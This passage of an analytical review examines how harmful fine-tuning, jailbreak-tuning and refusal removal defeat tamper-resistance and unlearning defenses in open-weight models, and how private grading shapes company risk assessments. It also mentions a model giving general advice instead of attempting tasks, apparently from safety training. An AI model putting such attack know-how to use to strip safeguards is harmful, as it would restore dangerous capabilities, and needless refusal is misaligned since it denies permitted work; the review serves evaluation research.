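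The table shows five of the methods, using the version of each that best combined unlearning with general ability. The first three columns are scores on WMDP's biology questions. MT-Bench, in the last column, rates the quality of written answers out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
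| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

With the other three methods, models scored between 64 and 71 per cent after tampering. Against prompts alone, RR kept the score near chance and did almost no damage to the model's writing, so a test limited to prompts would have made it look excellent. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but its models could barely write a coherent answer.

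Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. That figure isn't accurate for every attack, because their settings include runs of 25 and 50 steps. But the general finding doesn't depend on the exact number, since a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

They also checked whether the results of the suite's attacks could predict how well other attacks would work. The AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see. On 60 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as this secret attack. Fine-tuning may therefore give a cautious estimate of how well a model would resist an unknown prompt attack, even if its weights are private. However, all 65 models came from the same original model, and most were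 successive versions of one another.

The eleven attacks also amount to fewer than eleven independent tests. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their success, which means that many of them exploited much the same weaknesses.

Che and colleagues trained nearly all the defended models themselves. For TAR, they ran 200 training steps with 16-step simulated attacks, while the original used 750 training steps with 64-step attacks. This difference is one reason to include the released model as well. The team had little reason to make the defenses look bad, because it included developers of RepNoise and two of the other methods. In a second experiment, they tested nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked on all of those too.

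### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues had shown that a small change in an attack's settings could determine whether TAR held. *TamperBench* addresses this by searching for effective attack settings separately for each model and attack. Its researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For the defended versions, they used weights released by the defenses' developers, so flawed reproductions of the defenses can't explain the results.

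They ran nine attacks. Six train the model on harmful data: full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning, fine-tuning in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the training examples. Two fine-tune the model on ordinary books, as a user with no bad intentions might. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024). The researchers ran the attack on representations with only one published configuration, because repeating it would have taken too much computation. The other eight attacks, each tried 40 times on 21 models, made 6,720 trials.

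After each trial, a language model graded the answers to a set of harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The researchers also measured general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. A model's worst-case harmfulness is

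H = max s(a, t) over all attacks a and trials t with u(a, t) ≥ 0.9 · u₀

where s is the StrongREJECT score, u the MMLU-Pro score after tampering and u₀ the score before it. The condition excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. Without it, the search turned Qwen3-8B into a model that scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro instead of 59.

Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective on average. Smaller models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality, not because they refused more often. In a shorter test of two larger models, low-rank fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

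These scores may be slightly too high, because the search picks the best trial using the same grades it reports. This could matter for a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models, but not for the overall result.

After tampering, three of the five defended models were about as harmful as the undefended one: RR, LAT (which trains a model against changes to its internal representations) and ReFAT (which simulates the removal of refusal during training). CRL, which trains a model to separate harmful from harmless representations, did better when the fine-tuning data were harmless. But under malicious attacks its worst-case score was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model.

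TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the only clear improvement. Across the malicious attacks, it refused 38 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. A second grader, a small model trained for the purpose, gave TAR an average harmfulness score of 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. These averages overstate the protection, but TAR clearly made many attacks less effective.

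The loss of ability was again severe. Before any tampering, TAR scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro and the undefended model about 45. Part of the gap arose because TAR often failed to give the letter of its answer, but it still scored only 24 per cent when a language model graded its full responses. The limit on lost ability is also hard to interpret for TAR, because it allows a fall of 10 per cent from the defended model's own score, which for TAR is about 10 of the 560 questions. A tampered TAR model can stay within this limit and still be much less useful to an attacker than its harmfulness score suggests.

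The researchers also wrote their own versions of seven defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. This is weaker evidence than the tests on released weights. For one defense, RSN-Tune, they could not show that their version worked even against the harmless fine-tuning it was designed to withstand, although they had no more success with its developers' code.

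Some *TamperBench* developers also helped develop two of the five released defenses, CRL and LAT, so the team was attacking its own members' work as well as that of rivals. The tests covered only defenses that make a model refuse, so they provide no evidence about filtering training data as a defense.

### The gap between reported and outside results

Casper and colleagues contrast the thousands or tens of thousands of training examples in papers that propose defenses with the several hundred steps that outside tests support. *TamperBench* repeats this comparison but gives both figures in steps, which may exaggerate the gap.

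At 8 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps. At 32 per step, they take about 313 steps, which counts as "several hundred", so the gap disappears. For TAR, the gap remains whether it is measured in examples or steps, because its makers first claimed resistance to thousands of steps.

The figure of several hundred steps is also a judgement, which Casper and colleagues make "to the best of our knowledge". They cite 13 works in support but don't tabulate how long each defense lasted. They add that methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. The comparison is a fair summary by people who know the field well, but it isn't precise enough for calculating how much to discount a new claim.

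### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tried the simplest way to strengthen an attack, training for longer. They first surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some train the model to stay safe under any change to its weights or representations up to a fixed size. Others simulate a short attack (TAR), scramble harmful representations (RepNoise), or tie harmful and harmless abilities together (SEAM). Once the model is released, an attacker can exceed the limits assumed during training.

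Suppose a defense flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that the loss has a slope of 0.01 within a distance of 1 from those weights and a slope of 1 farther out. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the weights by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the attacker needs 1,000 steps to cross the flat region. After that, each step moves them by 0.1. A tester who stops after 500 steps sees almost no progress and may conclude that the defense works, although the attack is already halfway to the steeper region. Zloczower and colleagues present such a flat region as one possible mechanism, but they did not measure it in every defense.

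They then applied six of the defenses to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through the data three times, in 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability 21 times along the way.

In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The attack did not always reduce accuracy on general questions. With a defense called Vaccine on Llama 2, accuracy improved from 45 to 54 per cent while harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

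One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA gives extra weight to safety examples that the model easily forgets, and it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout all three runs. This protection lasted well beyond the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues describe, but the result fits their warning about side effects. Before the attack, the defended Zephyr answered 43 per cent of the general questions correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary version. On Llama 3.1, VAA gave almost no protection by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate.

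Each run used a single seed and the same harmful data, and the attackers did not try to adapt to particular defenses. They trained the defended models themselves, mostly with the original developers' code. They converted one defense, a method for unlearning weapons knowledge, to teach refusal instead, so its result is weak evidence about the original method. The comparison with undefended models is still useful because it distinguishes defenses that delay an attack from those that change its final result.

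### Counting the breaks

The table lists these suites and the main studies, covered in earlier sections, in which outsiders attacked several defenses. The meaning of "broken" differs in almost every row.

| Study | Tested | Broken | Partly broken | What counts as broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 | 10 | 0 | The attack evades the detector |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) | 9 | 6 | 1 | The claimed robustness fails completely |
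| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 | Up to 11 | At least 2 | Little accuracy remains |
| Croce and Hein (2020) | 49 models | 13 | 35 | Accuracy is over 10 points below the reported figure |
| Li, Han and colleagues (2024) | 4 | 4 | 0 | People succeed more than half the time |
| Zhan and colleagues (2025) | 8 | 8 | 0 | Attacks succeed more than half the time |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 | Most | The rest | Attacks succeed over 90% of the time |
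| Qi and colleagues (2025) | 2 | 2 | 0 | The original claim fails after small changes to the test |
| Che and colleagues (2025) | 8 | 7 | 1 | Tampering restores over 30 points |
| *TamperBench* (2026), released weights | 5 | 4 | 1 | Worst-case harmfulness is about the same as without a defense |
| Zloczower and colleagues (2026) | 6 | 6 | 0 | The model is more harmful after the attack than before |

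The "Tested" column adds up to 126, but the table covers fewer different defenses than that. RR, or Circuit Breakers, appears in four rows and TAR in three. Croce and Hein counted models, some of which came from the same paper.

### Can the counts give a base rate?

The failure rate can rise or fall depending on what counts as failure, which is one reason not to read the table as the chance that a new defense will fail. In Croce and Hein's results, 98 per cent of the models scored lower than reported, 27 per cent by more than 10 points and 16 per cent by more than 30. Zloczower and colleagues' criterion for failure is so easy to meet that it includes even VAA on Zephyr.

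The choice of targets probably makes the rate too high. Attackers look for defenses that seem breakable or illustrate an interesting mistake, and the 2018 study left out two defenses with mathematical proofs. Croce and Hein and the *TamperBench* team chose more broadly, but they could only test defenses whose model or code was available. This could bias their results the other way, since researchers who share their work may also test it more carefully.

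Unpublished failures also push the rate up. Suppose that attackers can break 60 per cent of the defenses they try, and that they publish 90 per cent of their successes but only 20 per cent of their failures. The published rate is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87 per cent

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. This problem affects test suites less, because their developers normally report every model they tested, although they might not publish a suite that broke nothing.

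Limited effort by testers lowers the measured failure rate, because a defense that survived may only have faced weak attacks. Mistakes in a tester's own version of a defense raise the rate. Such mistakes could affect the results of Che and colleagues and of Zloczower and colleagues, but not those for the five released models in *TamperBench*.

The studies also share authors. Carlini worked on five of the eleven in the table, and Casper worked on both Che and colleagues' study and *TamperBench*. The eleven studies therefore provide less independent evidence than studies by eleven separate groups would, though the overlap doesn't obviously bias the results in either direction. Where attackers had also developed some of the defenses, as in both of Casper's studies, any bias would probably favour those defenses.

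So the table can't give a failure rate for AI defenses in general, but it does support a narrower conclusion about training methods meant to make open-weight models refuse or forget. Che and colleagues, *TamperBench* and Zloczower and colleagues tested about 20 such methods across three studies, counting the researchers' own versions. None both withstood tampering and preserved general ability on every model tested. Even if these were 20 independent random draws from all such methods, a true success rate of up to 14 per cent would be consistent with the result, because all 20 would then fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The methods are not a random sample, and many resemble one another, so the uncertainty is larger.

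### Passing a fixed suite

Failing a standard suite is strong evidence against a defense, but passing proves little because the suite's attacks were not designed for that defense. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack. In their results, a version of k-Winners-Take-All, the defense meant to make gradients useless, kept 18.5 per cent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defense and reduced its accuracy to 0.16 per cent.

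A suite can also omit an entire type of attack. The nine attacks in *TamperBench* do not include abliteration. In one of Kuo and colleagues' comparisons, abliteration usually succeeded against TAR, the most resistant defense in *TamperBench*.

Once a suite is public, developers can tune a defense until it passes. *TamperBench* tried something similar with Booster, a defense that trains a model to learn less from a simulated harmful step. It tuned Booster's settings to resist a weak fine-tuning attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defense cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but harmfulness was at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack on the same defended model.

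## Results graded on private questions, rubrics or outputs

Developers can tune a defense to pass any test they can see, as the *TamperBench* team did with Booster. Companies keep some of their tests private for this reason and because questions about weapons, and especially good answers to them, can be dangerous to publish. Both are good reasons, but keeping tests private also prevents the kind of outside check that exposed the mistakes in the original tests of RepNoise and TAR.

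### Why developers withhold grading data

A rubric is often more dangerous than its question because it lists what a correct answer must contain, while the question may only describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of questions and detailed rubrics covering every stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. Publishing the rubrics would give readers expert-checked advice on creating such a threat.

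Some developers reduce the danger by asking about substitutes. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta used organisms that resemble dangerous ones but could do less harm. It still classes these tests as private, which is reasonable because the questions are useful only if working with the substitute is much like working with the real organism.

Publishing questions also risks leaking the answers, because later models may learn them in training and a model with a web browser can look them up. In its fine-tuning study, OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on BioLP-Bench, a public test about mistakes in laboratory protocols. This was a sensible way to imitate an attacker, but OpenAI could no longer use those questions to measure the result. For tests with web access, OpenAI blocked sites that might contain the answers, had a classifier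 flag possible cheating and reviewed every flagged run by hand.

OpenAI also created a test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 laboratory protocols that could not be found online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used, and if they had started from a published version, they changed at least several steps. They wrote three questions about each protocol, and OpenAI used one of the three to test its models and a group of experts.

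Leaked questions can hurt a developer by raising its model's score and making the model look more dangerous than it is. But if rival models have seen more of the questions, a new model will look less capable by comparison. In unlearning, a developer who knows the questions could suppress only those answers and leave related knowledge in place. Keeping the questions private prevents this only if the people building the defense can't see them either, and a company that writes and grades its own secret test can see them.

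### What outsiders can still check

Outsiders can still make some checks when one part of a test is withheld. The table shows whether they could still have found mistakes from public tests if one item had been missing and the rest available. The items include test code, which developers can also withhold.

| Withheld | Outsiders could still find | Outsiders would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | TAR's weakness to a gentler attack and its poor mathematics, by using other questions | The 405 WMDP questions that models can guess from the answer options |
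| Rubrics | Wrong verdicts by the automatic rules of Jain and colleagues, by reading outputs next to their scores | The faulty rule behind a wrong verdict, and which other scores it affects |
| Model outputs | The effect of the chat format on TAR, by running the model again | The repeated text that earned a high score in an attack on StruQ |
| Fine-tuning data | TAR's weakness to low-rank fine-tuning, by using similar data | The overlap between RepNoise's training and test questions |
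| Weights | The successful attacks behind TAR's low average, from the score for each attack | Any weakness that only a new attack on the same model would reveal |
| Test code | Sabre's impossible results, from the published figures | The line of code that caused them |

Public weights are the most useful item for testing a claim of tamper resistance. Suppose a company reports that its model scores badly on a secret biology test even after fine-tuning. An outsider can fine-tune the same model in a different way and test it on WMDP. If the WMDP score returns to normal, the model probably still has much of the knowledge that the company said fine-tuning couldn't recover. The company could reply that its secret test measures something else, so the result is stronger if scores on the two tests usually rise and fall together. The WMDP paper reports such agreement between its public and private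 biology questions. If the outsider's attack fails, that doesn't confirm the company's figure.

When outputs are secret, readers can't see how the grader reached a percentage. In a small example from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, the instructions used a dollar sign as part of a placeholder, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The scoring program then treated clear answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before scoring. Meta had a similar problem with answers in the wrong format and used a language model to extract the chosen option from each response.

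Both companies made corrections that could only raise models' scores on dangerous knowledge, which speaks well of their testing. But readers know about the problems only because the companies reported them. If the companies had missed them, the scores would have been too low for the same sort of reason as TAR's first WMDP score, and nobody without the questions and outputs could easily have noticed.

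### gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most thorough of the three company assessments here, because OpenAI attacked its own model before testing it. OpenAI imitated an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

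The study estimates how dangerous the model could become after tampering. This is different from tamper resistance. As before, c(t) is the model's ability after a tampering attempt t. Let H be the level of ability that OpenAI considers a high risk. The two claims are

Low risk after tampering: c(t) < H for every attempt t within the attacker's budget

Tamper resistance: every attempt t that restores the forbidden ability costs at least B

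A model that was never very capable can meet the first condition without any safeguard. A very capable model could meet the second and still be dangerous when used by someone able to spend B. OpenAI claimed only that gpt-oss met the first. It had removed the model's refusals without much difficulty, and it wrote that safe releases in future would probably need new methods, such as TAR, to stop users from tuning models for certain tasks.

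OpenAI ran these main tests itself:

| Test | Questions or tasks | Answers and grading |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 public questions, rewritten without answer options | Short written answers, with GPT-4o as grader |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Private | Long written answers, with private rubrics and o1-preview as grader |
| Tacit knowledge | Private | Multiple choice |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 questions on protocols not available online | Short written answers |
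| Hacking exercises | Public | The model must find a hidden piece of text |
| Cyber range | Five simulated networks | The model must reach a set goal in the network |

It also ran four biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from biotechnology.

The cybersecurity results depend little on private grading. Most of the hacking exercises come from public competitions, and the score depends on whether a model finds the hidden text. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models, but anyone can download the original gpt-oss, train it on similar exercises and compare the scores.

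The biology results are harder to check. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent on those questions, and it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's conclusion that the model remained below the high-risk level therefore rested largely on troubleshooting, where it did worse than experts. Both troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, require written answers, so the score depends on how strictly the grader marks them.

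According to the model card, OpenAI checked its grader for the long-form questions by comparing o1-preview's verdicts with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments. The check is useful, but OpenAI gives no rate of agreement and does not say how many answers the expert marked. It is also unclear whether the expert marked new answers after the adjustments. If not, the grader may agree with the expert on the answers used to correct it and do worse on others. OpenAI describes no similar check of GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, although that test mattered more to the conclusion.

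A modest grading error could have changed the result. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the ProtocolQA questions correctly, and the grader rejects one correct answer in five but never accepts a wrong one. The reported score is

0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent

The highest expert score OpenAI has published for this test is 54 per cent, so the model would appear to score below that when it really scored above it. The error would matter less if the same grader had marked the experts' answers just as strictly.

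OpenAI also explains this 54 per cent differently in its two accounts. In the study, OpenAI describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, OpenAI describes it as the experts' consensus score and gives the median expert's score as 42 per cent. Readers would need the experts' answers to resolve the discrepancy.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it did not greatly advance what was already available. A strict grader would affect this conclusion less, because the same grader marked every model. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser but did not fine-tune the other models, so the study probably understates what those models could do after tampering and overstates what gpt-oss adds.

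Better grading would not measure how far the fine-tuning was from the best possible attack. OpenAI notes that its fine-tuning data were fairly small and that it did not try adding back the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's Code World Model, or CWM, is an open-weight model for writing and analysing computer programs. It has 32 billion parameters. In May 2026 Meta reported how it compared with three other open models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, on public and private tests. These are some of the biology and chemistry results from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*:

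| Test | Access | CWM | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Public | 78.1% | 83.2 to 86.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | Public | 64.6% | 65.9 to 76.5% |
| BioLP-Bench | Public | 17.7% | 12.5 to 25.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Private | 32.7% | 38.5 to 47.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Private | 23.8% | 25.7 to 40.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Private | 31.2% | 33.2 to 48.1% |
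| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy (single answer) | Private | 69.5% | 71.1 to 76.5% |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Private | 43.6% | 46.0 to 51.0% |

CWM had the lowest score on all five private tests and on two of the three public ones. Some of the gaps are much smaller than the margins of error. On the pathogen test, for example, CWM scored 31.2 per cent, give or take 7.8 points, and Qwen3-Coder 33.2 per cent. The results support Meta's conclusion that CWM knows no more about dangerous biology than open models people can already download. The public tests alone support much the same conclusion, so readers don't have to rely much on the private ones.

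The private tests in the table are easier to grade because they are multiple-choice with fixed answers, whereas the public BioLP-Bench has open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers. Whether a test's questions are public therefore doesn't determine how objective its grading is. With a fixed answer key, the remaining risks are bad questions, wrong keys and faulty extraction of answers.

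Meta's cybersecurity tests included 12 private challenges in which a model had to take control of a program. CWM solved one, and the other models solved one or two each. The grading is simple, but there were too few challenges to tell much about which model is more capable.

Meta did not test tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it intended to explore such fine-tuning in later assessments. The assumption is weak for an open-weight model because one expert can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. OpenAI notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

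Removing refusals would probably not have changed CWM's WMDP scores, because Meta saw no refusals from CWM on those questions. It might have changed the cybersecurity results, because Meta noticed that models sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, and suspected safety training as a cause. Fine-tuning on relevant biology could also have raised the scores. The assessment therefore applies only to the model as Meta released it, and a private test with perfect grading would have had the same limit.

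### Reflection's Beam

Reflection released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). The technical report followed in November.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with 12 other open models, using several kinds of grading. Three of SecureBio's biology tests have fixed answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong ones. Beam scored 61 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models, though the top five were within one point of each other. SecureBio's reference score for human experts is 31 per cent.

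This 61 per cent may not be comparable with CWM's 31.2 per cent, even though Meta used a test with the same name. Reflection used a release from July 2026, two months after Meta's report, and SecureBio's other tests had changed as well. The text-only virology test had 101 questions in the OpenAI and Meta studies and 107 in Reflection's, and World-Class Biology grew from 70 questions to 96. When the questions are private, readers can't tell how much of a change in score comes from the new questions.

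World-Class Biology requires written answers, which Reflection graded with a jury of three language models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b). The jurors had SecureBio's explanations and rubrics, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. All three were also among the 13 models compared, so each helped to grade its own answers. If they favoured those answers, Beam would look less capable relative to its rivals. The majority rule limits this effect, and there is no evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders would need the answers and rubrics to rule it out.

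Reflection did check another of its graders against human labels. Three people independently labelled the same 600 responses as an answer, a refusal or something else, and the language-model judge agreed with the majority in 91.5 per cent of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reflection's account of this check is far more informative than OpenAI's account of its biology grader. But recognising a refusal is easier than recognising a correct answer to a difficult biology question, and Reflection describes no similar comparison with human experts for its three-model jury.

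Keeping questions private is easier to justify for the cybersecurity tests. The security company Irregular supplied 50 unpublished hacking challenges, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions. A challenge counted as solved only if Beam produced the exact hidden text, which left little room for grading mistakes. However, outsiders can't judge how realistic the challenges were.

Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. An expert graded the plans with a rubric of 14 items. The rubric's developers had left out several key items to avoid revealing dangerous information, so the scores did not reflect whether participants got those parts right.

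Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 participant who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection accepts that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives material help to novices. Ten people per model are too few to support that conclusion. Even if 39 per cent of such novices could score above zero with Beam, a group of ten would include at most one of them about 5 per cent of the time. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

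Reflection's safety tests did not include harmful fine-tuning. The closest thing to a change in the weights was a test of two quantized versions of Beam. The full model refused harmful requests or redirected the user 88.9 per cent of the time, and the quantized versions 88.5 and 89.7 per cent. This is useful because quantization can undo unlearning, but the test did not include an attempt to remove the safeguards. Reflection also recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning, so its users will routinely change the model in ways these tests did not cover.

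Reflection plans to publish the test suite behind the 88.9 per cent figure. Outsiders could then fine-tune Beam and use the same questions to measure how easily its refusals disappear. They would not need Reflection's permission or its private biology data.

### How much confidence a pass should add

None of the three companies claimed that its model resists tampering. An example with invented numbers can show how much a reader should believe such a claim if a developer had tested and graded it privately. In this example, a defense is sound if it withstands every attack within its stated threat model.

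Suppose that 10 per cent of defenses are sound and that sound ones always pass. Unsound ones pass their authors' test 80 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 defenses, 100 are sound and pass, and 720 of the 900 unsound ones also pass. A defense that passed is therefore sound with probability

100 / (100 + 720) ≈ 12 per cent

The test has raised confidence only from 10 to 12 per cent. Now suppose that outsiders run a harder test, which unsound defenses pass only 10 per cent of the time. Only 90 unsound defenses pass, and the probability becomes

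100 / (100 + 90) ≈ 53 per cent

In general, if s is the share of defenses that are sound and u is the probability that an unsound one passes,

P(sound, given a pass) = s / (s + (1 − s) · u)

The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions:

| Share of defenses that are sound | If unsound ones pass 80% of the time | If they pass 50% of the time | If they pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
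| 5% | 6% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 35% | 46% | 81% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 91% |

Readers can reasonably disagree about the first column, because the published record isn't enough to establish a general failure rate for defenses, and a reader who starts out more optimistic will end up more optimistic. But passing the authors' test adds little in any row, since it multiplies the odds that a defense is sound by only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Passing the outside test multiplies them by 10.

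Private grading can raise or lower u, the share of unsound defenses that pass. If secrecy hides grading errors and raises u from 80 to 90 per cent, confidence after a pass is 11 per cent in the 10 per cent row. If secrecy stops builders from tuning the defense to the questions and lowers u to 50 per cent, confidence is 18 per cent. In this example, either change affects confidence less than replacing the authors' test with one that most unsound defenses fail.

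The example assumes that a sound defense never fails the outside test, but in a real test it might. A grader may mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, or the testers may use attacks outside the threat model. If sound defenses pass only 70 per cent of the time, a pass raises confidence in a defense to 44 per cent instead of 53.

It also assumes that each defense is tested only once. Suppose a developer submits five versions of an unsound defense and reports only the best result. If each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass about 41 per cent of the time. Confidence after a pass then falls from 53 to 21 per cent, even if the developer has never seen any of the questions. Developers have good reason to test repeatedly, because they can learn what to fix from each failure. Reflection, for example, had the security company Gray Swan run automated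 attacks throughout Beam's development. But a pass on the same test that guided a defense's development is weaker evidence than a pass on a new one.

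## Outside grading when the data cannot be published

A developer that cannot publish its test data can still show it to a few outsiders. How much this helps depends on what the outsiders are allowed to do, because each way a reported pass can mislead takes a different kind of access to detect. The attack may have been too weak, the test program may have had a fault, the grader may have missed successful attacks, or the developer may have reported only its best results.

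### Marking old answers and designing new attacks

The easiest check is to have outsiders regrade the stored answers. This can correct the scores of the attacks the developer tried, since the original grader may have been too lenient towards the defense, but it can't show whether those attacks were too weak. The highest corrected score is therefore still only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. If a better attack that nobody ran would have raised the score from 30 to 60 per cent, regrading the stored answers would not reveal it.

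Regrading TAR would have confirmed the low biology scores after most of the original attacks. But Qi and colleagues recovered the missing knowledge by lengthening the warm-up, which they could do only because they had the weights and could train the model.

| What outsiders may do | Weak attack | Faulty test program | Lenient grader | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark stored answers again | Not noticed | Rarely noticed | Noticed | Noticed only if they get every run |
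| Read the methods and question the developer | Sometimes noticed | Sometimes noticed, more often with the code | Sometimes noticed | Sometimes noticed |
| Run their own tests on a model the developer supplies | Noticed for prompts, not for tampering | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed for the abilities they test |
| Fine-tune the model and test it themselves | Often noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed for the attacks they try |

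Outsiders who check a claim of tamper resistance need permission to design attacks and a way to train the model. Releasing the weights gives everyone both, but the developer can't take the model back afterward.

### The outside reviews of gpt-oss

For its study of gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the attack but not to carry out their own. The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour meeting with its researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

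METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and published its own account. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss. METR first saw a draft and transcripts from an attack on o4-mini. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss afterwards, so the reviewers could still influence that attack.

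Some of the reviewers' advice made the attack stronger. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR suggested fine-tuning on data more like that test, and OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. OpenAI also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviews.

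METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for calling a model a high risk. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as carried out, but METR considers it only partly addressed because OpenAI still did not say which expert scores a model would have to beat. The card gives an indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent for TroubleshootingBench, but no rule for combining the tests. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR says OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, while OpenAI says it carried out nine.

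Readers know about this disagreement because METR could publish its side. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. METR writes that its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review because few groups outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for such an attack. That is a fair reason not to ask outsiders to repeat the whole study, but not a reason to exclude smaller attacks. *TamperBench*, for example, used low-rank fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can also design an attack and let the developer run it, which is close to what happened with the protocol data.

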